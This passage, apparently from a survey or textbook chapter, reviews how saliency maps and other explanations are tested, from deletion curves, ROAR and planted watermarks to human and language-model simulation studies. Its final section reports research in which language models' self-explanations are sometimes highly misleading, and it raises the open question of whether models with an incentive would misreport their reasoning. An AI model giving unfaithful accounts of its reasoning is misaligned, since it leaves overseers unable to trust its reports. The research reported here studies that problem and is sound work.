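Failing this test can rule a method out for a particular task. Adebayo and colleagues describe this in terms of *invariances*, the changes to a model or its data that leave an explanation the same. If a method's maps don't change when the parameters do, it can't help find faults in those parameters, though it might still be suitable for showing what the architecture alone responds to. The failure counts only if the randomised model behaves differently from the original and the maps don't look alike merely because of how they were drawn or how their similarity was measured.

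Passing the tests establishes much less than failing them. A faulty program that reversed the sign of every gradient would pass exactly as well as the gradient itself, because its maps would change just as much, but those maps would mark every helpful pixel as harmful. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

Other kinds of explanation face the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotions in a dead salmon. It proposes testing every interpretability finding against the same network with random parameters, and calls even this "a low bar". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison for sparse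 autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into simpler features. Another model then describes those features in words. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, so a short description of them could be correct. A high score therefore showed that a feature was easy to describe, not that the model had learned it.

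## Testing a map by changing the input or planting a known answer

The *deletion test* changes the photograph and keeps the model the same. A saliency map ranks the photograph's pixels or patches from most to least important. Researchers remove them in that order, usually by painting over them in one colour, and record the category's score or probability after each step. If the ranking is accurate, the score should fall quickly.

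### The deletion curve and its area

Suppose a photograph has four patches and a model gives "greyhound" a probability of 0.8. The dog's face contributes 0.5 and each of the other patches 0.1, and the contributions add up. Removing the patches one at a time, starting with the face, gives the probabilities 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Plotted against the share of the photograph removed, they form a *deletion curve*. To get the area under it, we average the probabilities at the start and end of each step, which gives 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and then take the mean, 0.25. A map that ranks the face last gives an area of 0.55. Random orders average 0.4, so a map has to score below that to beat chance.

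The *insertion test* starts from a blank image and adds the most important patches first, so a larger area is better. The best order in the example gives 0.55. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. This would give 0.30 for the best map here and 0 for a random one. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies both tests to a model that writes text about images, and measures how probable the model's original response remains after removing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels.

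The curve depends only on the order of the patches, so it can't check the sizes of the attributions. It can also mislead when features can substitute for each other. In the capped two-input network at (2, 1), removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so whichever is removed first looks unimportant. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise this objection for any model that needs just one of two features.

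### Damage or lost information?

The main flaw of the deletion test is that a photograph covered in grey dots is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the score may fall because of the damage rather than because the model has lost something it relied on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in a ResNet-50 that classified 76.7% of photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there.

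Their test, *ROAR* (remove and retrain), builds on this. For each attribution method, they removed the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, trained five networks from scratch, and averaged their accuracies. A good map should lead to low accuracy, because it should identify the pixels that the remaining ones can't replace. The table gives the results for 90% removal on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

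| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

The three basic methods mostly did worse than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues write that they did worse on all three datasets and at every level of removal, but the paper's figures include exceptions. With only 10% of pixels removed, guided backpropagation slightly beat random removal on all three datasets.

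The two successful methods both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. One averages the squares of the gradients and the other takes their variance. Squaring a single gradient map helped only a little. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain the large improvement, but they noticed that the two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

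### A retrained network is a different model

ROAR evaluates one network's maps by the accuracy of other, retrained networks. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only feature x1, where a retrained model could do equally well with x2. The original model's map correctly marks x1, but it fails the test because removing x1 doesn't lower accuracy after retraining. In the earlier loan example, x1 could be annual income and x2 monthly income. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly treats ROAR more as an indicator of whether a method finds a dataset's key features.

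Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless or redundant, and removing more of them should eventually show which. A fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence than no fall.

Their demonstration that retraining is necessary also illustrates the problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other twelve first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took to mean that the test had wrongly favored the worst possible ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative features. But all 16 features shared some noise, and a model can use an uninformative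 feature to cancel noise in an informative one.

Suppose three features equal s + n, 2s + n and n, where s determines the label and n is noise. One model recovers s exactly by subtracting the third feature from the second and halving the result. The third feature alone contains no information about the label, but setting it to 0 changes the model's output to s + n/2, so the deletion test correctly shows that this model relies on it. A retrained model can recover s without the third feature by subtracting the first from the second, so ROAR correctly shows that the remaining features contain enough information. Explaining the original model requires the deletion test's result.

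### Filling the gaps more naturally

Retraining creates another problem, because a new network can learn from the shape of the holes. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the holes are on the same side, and the retrained network can read the answer from them. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using small photographs in ten categories. A network that saw only which pixels were missing reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's maps, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs.

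Their alternative, *ROAD* (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four that share a side by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. If the side neighbours have a brightness of 60 and the diagonal ones 48, the pixel gets 40 + 16 = 56. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled areas by their smoothness.

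The new filling made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a single fill colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, and one method went from last to first. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, so ROAD skips the retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

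Agreement between versions of a test doesn't show that any of them measures accuracy, since they may share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found one such bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using any map. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% accurate when they formed one random rectangle. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a whole bird that way. So when Hooker and colleagues compared maps with random pixels, they were partly comparing compact removal with scattered removal, which may explain why methods that removed whole objects did so well.

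Song and colleagues then blurred finished maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. The smoothness of the unblurred maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR scores. Smoothing also helped in a separate experiment. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced a method that did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in ROAR, but performed about equally once the researchers smoothed its maps.

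Song and colleagues also prove, with a small example, that a useless map can get the better score. In their example, the first of two features determines the label. A map that marks the first feature for some models and the second for others leaves the label readable in some of the data. A fixed map that always marks the first feature removes the label every time, so it scores better even though it contains no information about any model. They want researchers to report the smoothness of the maps next to the scores, but they don't advise giving up ROAR or ROAD.

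### The breast MRI study

Such choices can change the result in a medical application. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and kept 116 for testing. The network is a *vision transformer*, which cuts each slice of a scan into patches and uses *attention weights* to set how much each patch draws on the others.

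They removed patches in steps of 5% and replaced them in four ways. In three, they painted the patches black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, *attention masking*, blocks the chosen patches inside the network so that no other patch can use information from them. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for random removal and three of the saliency methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout follows the attention weights through all the layers and combines them with gradients.

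| Replacement | Random order | HiResCAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the methods were barely distinguishable from random removal, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With three categories, an uninformed guess has a probability of about 0.33, so the black patches, whose value was far outside the range of any real scan, seem to have ruined the prediction regardless of their order. With attention masking, random removal did much less harm, and all three methods clearly beat it. The random column indicates how much of the fall comes from damage.

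The choice of category also mattered. Plain attention weights give the same map for every diagnosis, while Grad-CAM gives a different map for each. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made a version of each gradient-based method that averages its maps over the three diagnoses. Averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. Last-layer attention scored 0.407, which is better than the averaged Grad-CAM but worse than the ordinary version. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore comes from targeting a specific diagnosis. This helps a doctor who asks about "malignant", but it isn't evidence that Grad-CAM traces the network's calculation better.

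Other choices affected the order of the top two methods. They tied on the full deletion curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117), and Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). The confidence intervals overlap in each case, so the study doesn't establish a winner. Poolpol and colleagues say patch size can also change results, but they report no comparison of sizes. For GMAR, another of the seven methods, they give a deletion area of 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another for what appears to be the same test.

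They recommend attention masking for transformers, separate comparisons for methods that do and don't depend on the category, and a quantitative test before any clinician interprets a map. They warn against judging a map by whether it highlights the lesion. Most of the category-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their scores differed substantially.

Poolpol and colleagues reasonably prefer attention masking because it removes a patch without inventing a new one. They also favour it because it separates the methods more widely, but this is weaker support, since a test biased towards smooth maps would do the same. HiResCAM was designed to correct Grad-CAM's misplaced highlights, yet it scored worse. Grad-CAM's maps were more diffuse, so smoothness may have helped, though the study didn't test this. The network was also right in only 57% of test cases. Poolpol and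 colleagues rightly reply that an accurate explanation should describe a weak model as well as a strong one, but the methods may still rank differently on a better network.

Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Researchers can also search directly for rankings with good deletion and insertion areas, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does, but a high score on those areas is then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. The paper therefore also measures the smallest change that alters the predicted category, and checks how its scores depend on the way it perturbs the images.

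### Making a model use a known feature

A more direct test uses a model whose important features researchers already know. For example, they can add a watermark to every image in one category, train a network on the images, and check whether its maps highlight the watermark. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced an early benchmark of images and models with known differences in which features matter. On this benchmark, some methods were more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important.

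However, a network may ignore the watermark if it can recognise the objects without it. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which the background always matched the label, dog or bird, and the correct map was supposed to mark only the background. They found that a network could reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so the map assumed to be correct might be wrong.

They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so that nothing about the birds predicted the new labels. They then altered only the images with a positive label, using five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blur, noise, a change of brightness and a change of hue. A network that doesn't use the alteration can't be expected to get more than 50% right, and its chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right by luck is practically zero.

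They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For those 70, they calculated the share of the total attribution that fell in the area where an alteration could appear. This share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that a random map would have scored.

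The results depended heavily on the kind of alteration. SHAP's attribution to a watermark grew as the network learned to use it, but other combinations of method and alteration showed weak or erratic trends. SHAP also did better with larger watermarks, although people need the most help with artefacts they can't easily see. Methods generally detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though a network can classify an image as negative because the watermark is missing.

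A correct gradient map can fall far short of the 100% target. Suppose a score is 10 times a watermark feature, which is 1 or 0, minus 5, plus 0.001 times each of 50,000 other pixel values. Those values vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so together they typically shift the score by about 0.2, which never changes the classification. But their gradients add up to 50, and the watermark's gradient is 10, so a correct gradient map gives the watermark only 17% of the total. Zhou and colleagues know which feature makes high accuracy possible, but not how much every other pixel moves the score, which is what a gradient measures. Their low percentages therefore show that a viewer could be misled, but not that each method's calculation was wrong.

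The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A network learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. Some researchers read attention weights as a measure of importance. In this network, articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight and made up 7.9% of the words.

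### Artificial birds and handmade models

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured what each trained network relies on instead of assuming it. They generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Because they drew the birds by computer, they could remove a beak and show what would be behind it. They also included birds with missing parts in the training images, and counted any species that matched the remaining parts as correct. A bird without a beak was therefore not an unusual input, so this test avoids the flaw of the deletion test without retraining the network.

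One of Hesse and colleagues' checks removes each part in turn, records how far the score falls, and compares the falls with the attribution that the map gives each part. Another allows for networks that need only some of the parts. If either the beak and tail or the wings and feet are enough to identify a species, the map can match either set. They used these and other checks to compare 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines it with removal tests on real photographs.

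Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks because removing one part at a time treats the network as if it processed each part separately. They accept this simplification because the model's full causal structure is too complex to understand.

Newer benchmarks plant answers in other kinds of data. Baer's (2026) *xaitimesynth* software adds a distinctive pattern at a known point in a time series. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, some very small, on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background can't be used to predict the shape, so any highlight there counts as an error. But a network could distinguish a triangle from a circle by a single corner, and an accurate map that marked only that corner would lose points for missing the rest of the triangle.

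*XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only with handcrafted models, because training doesn't guarantee that a network uses the features its designers intended. The capped two-input network is such a model, since anyone can read what it does from its five parameters. But handcrafted models are necessarily simple, and a method that explains one correctly may still fail on a network with millions of learned parameters.

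### Shortcuts the user doesn't suspect

In the tests above, the researcher knows where to look, but a hospital that buys a network usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the hospital's situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one category of each dataset. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the network had placed in other categories. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this moved more than 85% of those images into the shortcut's category, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and category.

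The comparison used SSIM, the image similarity index from the randomisation tests. For hand X-rays with a tag, networks that relied on the tag produced maps fairly similar to the expected map, which marks only the tag. The similarity was between 0.65 and 0.67 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. For knee X-rays it was lower, between 0.47 and 0.51 for the first three methods and 0.76 for guided backpropagation. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

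The maps also highlighted tags that the network ignored. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks had a similarity of 0.76 with the map that marks only the tag, compared with 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag. A user who sees a bright tag in such a map therefore can't conclude that the network uses it.

The researchers made maps of X-rays without the tag, to imitate a user who doesn't know about it. They compared the maps of normal networks with those of networks that relied on the tag, and concluded that the methods gave no clear warning. For hand X-rays, though, the maps from three of the four methods did differ between the two kinds of network, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own scale. But retraining alone can change a map considerably, and the paper's measure doesn't separate that effect from the effect of relying on the tag.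 A user also has no normal network to compare with, and a map of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag.

In a study by Adebayo and colleagues with 200 participants, people who saw SmoothGrad maps didn't conclusively reject the faulty model, even after a warning about possible shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to that study with a different way of measuring detection, and concludes that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

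Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspected shortcut by making maps of images that contain it, for the category it is associated with. But someone who already suspects a tag can add it to images and count how many predictions change, as the researchers did to select their networks. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about watermarks. Maps would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but the evidence for that use is the weakest.

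### What planted cases say about ordinary models

Planted features are usually easier to find than natural ones because they have a fixed place, predict the label almost perfectly and don't overlap with other useful features. A method that misses them is therefore unlikely to be reliable for harder cases of the same kind. Finding them is weaker evidence that a method will work elsewhere. SHAP's good results on watermarks didn't extend to other alterations of the same bird photographs, and methods that found a tag missed a blurred background. There is little reason to expect success on a planted feature to extend to a natural feature in a different network.

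Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before explaining the actual model. The developers train a similar network that has to use a known feature, then check whether their chosen method reveals it. A hospital worried about text on its X-rays could plant text in its own images and train the same architecture on them. This test is closer to the hospital's actual use than a public benchmark is, but the developers still have to guess what kind of shortcut to plant.

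When no answer is known, one can test specific claims about the model by running it on altered inputs or, as later work does, by switching off parts of the network. Molnar's Grad-CAM map highlighted the area around the book next to the dog. To check whether this area affected the "greyhound" score, one could replace it in turn with plain floor, a blurred copy and part of another photograph, running VGG-16 each time. One should do the same with other areas of the same size and shape, because a compact hole does more damage than scattered ones. If replacing the area around the book lowers the score much more than replacing the other areas, whatever the replacement, that area mattered to this prediction.

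## Testing whether people can use an explanation

A deletion test doesn't involve people reading the saliency map, so it can't show whether the map helps them. To measure interpretability, researchers have to give explanations to people. In a *simulation test*, one group of participants studies examples of a model's inputs and outputs with explanations, and another group studies the same examples without the explanations. Both groups then predict the model's output on new inputs. If the explanations are useful, the first group should predict more accurately.

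Participants have to predict the model's answer even when they know it is wrong. In the user study in *Keeping Parts Honest*, if the model misidentified a bird and a participant recognised the bird and chose the correct species, the participant had failed to simulate the model.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, express the benefit as a ratio called *utility*:

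accuracy of people trained with explanations / accuracy of people trained without them

If people predict 60% of the model's outputs correctly without maps and 75% with them, the utility is 1.25. Participants see the maps only while they are learning. If they also saw maps during the test, a useless map that was red for every "wolf" and blue for every "husky" would get a perfect score, because people could read the answer off it.

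### One score for two qualities

People will predict the model's outputs badly if the explanation is wrong or if they can't follow it. A good score therefore requires both accuracy and interpretability, but we can't tell from a bad score which is missing.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled how accurate an explanation was and tested how well people could use it. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated classifier labelled A or B. Each curve had one decisive stretch, a peak for A or a valley for B, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. One group saw a heatmap that highlighted the decisive stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without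 it. The heatmap stayed visible throughout, but it showed only where to look, not whether the label was A or B.

| Highlight in the right place | Average share of labels predicted | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

In the 70% group, most of the highlight was still in the right place, but people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was too uncertain to interpret. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than none.

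Even with perfectly accurate heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, and many others stayed near chance. For those people, the explanation was accurate but not interpretable. Of the 23, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. The other 11 may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them, or they may have believed a wrong rule that usually gave the right label.

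### Why ratings can't replace the test

Researchers still ask people whether an explanation is clear, which is easier than testing whether they can use it. In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate, on a five-point scale, whether a saliency map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. But the students never had to use the information, so they couldn't find out whether it was enough. Such ratings show whether a map is plausible, but a plausible map may not be faithful to the model.

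Baer and colleagues collected ratings as well as predictions. Among participants shown fully accurate heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the classifier worked. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% still agreed, although their predictions were hardly better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with performance in the group with fully accurate heatmaps, and mostly not at all in the others. The ratings were therefore informative only when the explanations were accurate, and users normally can't check whether they are.

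### When people see every coefficient

An exact description is short enough to read only if the model is very simple. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work through small models on given inputs. Researchers usually consider these types of model interpretable, but people made more mistakes as the number of operations grew.

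Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested exact descriptions in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either all of its weights, also called *coefficients*, or none. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

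People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, were best at predicting its output. People who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model were worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 new participants. Both lists of coefficients were equally exact, since anyone with a calculator could have used either one to work out the model's prediction.

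Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. The model's price estimates were better on average than people's own, so they would have done best to follow it. But people who saw the two coefficients followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing inside it.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a large error. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction for it was far too high, with the bathrooms alone adding $1.05 million. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't.

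The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the coefficients did no harm. In the fourth experiment, the coefficients did harm again, but they had no significant effect on people who also saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. These results support the researchers' explanation. However, the third experiment also changed which earlier estimate people had in front of them, which may have influenced their answers.

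Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did find the model's fault by studying its coefficients in advance. They noticed how much an extra bathroom raised the predicted price, and designed the odd apartment to exploit this. They suggest that software should hide a model's coefficients until a user asks for them, and should warn users about unusual cases.

### When people see saliency maps

Colin and colleagues ran simulation tests of six saliency methods with 1,150 people on three tasks. Each participant had three rounds of five training images and seven test images. After the researchers removed careless participants, about 30 remained for each method and task. A control group saw maps, computed without the model, of what tends to catch the eye in a picture. The table gives the utility of each kind of map, where 1 means no better than training without maps.

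| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control, made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Grad-CAM was the most helpful method for predicting this classifier's outputs. In the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the outputs correctly, compared with 63% for those who had trained without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave a statistically significant benefit.

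In the second task, the classifier distinguished two plant families with similarly shaped leaves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped people significantly, but Grad-CAM didn't. Its coarse maps are probably better at highlighting a snowy background than the veins of a leaf.

None of the methods helped with the fox images, half of which the network had misclassified. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map doesn't show what about a highlighted area mattered, such as which ear shape means "kit fox". Maps were indeed less useful when the areas they highlighted looked similar in both categories. But the maps failed on only one of three tasks, so something else about the fox images could be responsible.

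Deletion scores predicted poorly how much a map helped people, and if anything the maps with better scores helped slightly less. Colin and colleagues also conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, since the control maps scored slightly below 1 on two tasks and slightly above 1 on the third.

Maps can also fail to alert people to a wrong prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In one type of study, participants saw a photograph and a map for the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the category names so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. For bird photographs with Grad-CAM maps, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For photographs of ordinary objects, the figures were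 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. However, no group judged the predictions without maps, so the study shows only that the maps did little to help people notice errors.

Other participants saw four maps of the same bird photograph, one for each of four possible species, and tried to pick the correct species. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%. They also tried to pick the species the network had chosen, which is a simulation test with the maps left visible. They succeeded 69.2% of the time when the network was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong.

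The same test included BagNet, a network that makes a heatmap for each category, adds up the values in each one and chooses the category with the highest total. This design makes the heatmaps accurate about the last step of the calculation, and participants only had to find the one with the most red. They did so in 50.4% of cases when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the four heatmaps looked too similar. After participants had finished all these tasks and learned their scores, their average rating of how well they understood the method fell from 3.8 to 3.5.

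### How a simulation test can mislead

People can do well on a simulation test without using the explanation. If a classifier labels 90% of photographs correctly, someone who ignores the maps and just names the animal will predict 90% of its outputs. Colin and colleagues guarded against this in the husky and fox tasks by choosing images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which lowers that person's score to 50%.

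Even this precaution can fail when the participants are language models, which some researchers now use because human studies are expensive. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of a text classification task and the names of the categories. On several datasets, the language models predicted more than 70% of a classifier's outputs, although half of those outputs were wrong. Always giving the true category would have scored 50%, so the language models must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations improved the predictions only slightly.

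Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" stops the language models from relying on prior knowledge, but explanations can then score well by revealing the hidden names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a fake explanation that only stated the category's real name, for example that Class 0 was "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every genuine concept-based method. They recommend including such a fake explanation in every test of this kind to measure how much of a score comes from leaked names.

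The measured benefit also depends on who makes the predictions and which inputs they are tested on. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), people and language models saw a yes-or-no question, another model's answer to it and a follow-up question, then predicted that model's answer to the follow-up. Both people and language models predicted better when they also saw the model's explanation. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted well without explanations. The gain also depended on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions.

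A test on ordinary inputs can miss a rare fault. Suppose a loan model decides by income, except that it rejects everyone from one postcode, where 1 in 200 applicants lives. An explanation that mentions only income lets people predict at least 99.5% of the decisions. If the test uses 20 random applicants, there is a 90% chance that none comes from that postcode, in which case the explanation gets a perfect score. Researchers can include unusual inputs on purpose, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with the three-bathroom apartment, but they first need some idea of where the model might go wrong.

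### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can explain its answer in words, but it generates that explanation as it does any other text, and nobody derives it from the model's parameters. Mayne, Kang and colleagues used a simulation test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) to find out how much such explanations reveal. They tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

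Each model answered questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. The researchers paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset, usually another real record that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. This gave 7,000 pairs. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to the second question, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without. The researchers measured the gain as

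(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%. The explanations helped for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, with gains between 11% and 37%. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

Explanations can't remove all the errors, because some models give different answers to the same question. One model had a measured gain of 36%, and even someone who always knew its most likely answer would reach only 78%.

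About 5% to 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. The stated principle can't explain both choices. When the task was to predict people's incomes, however, changes to education made misleading explanations more common, but changes to sex, race or age didn't. Mayne and colleagues therefore think most failures happen because models have difficulty describing the important factors, not because they are hiding social bias.

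To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points across the families, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take this drop as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. That may be right, but about nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first model's parameters or internal calculations. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from task reasoning that many models share.

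In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about short texts. Reasoning that a Llama model wrote before its answer improved predictions of its answers to other questions by 24 percentage points, and predictions of other models' answers by 18 points on average. They also put attributions into words and tested them the same way. Naming the most important word hardly helped, while quoting the most important sentence improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. An attribution's usefulness can therefore depend heavily on the size of the pieces it scores.

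Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's outputs on related inputs. This is a weaker requirement than correctly describing how the model produced its output. For example, a description of a program that computes 2(x + y) lets someone perfectly predict the output of a program that computes 2x + 2y. An explanation that passes the test contains correct information about how the model's answers depend on its inputs, but the model may have reached those answers by steps other than those described.

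The models in this study also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the gains would persist if a model had such an incentive, and warn that an average gain may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

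## Interpretable descriptions built from the parameters

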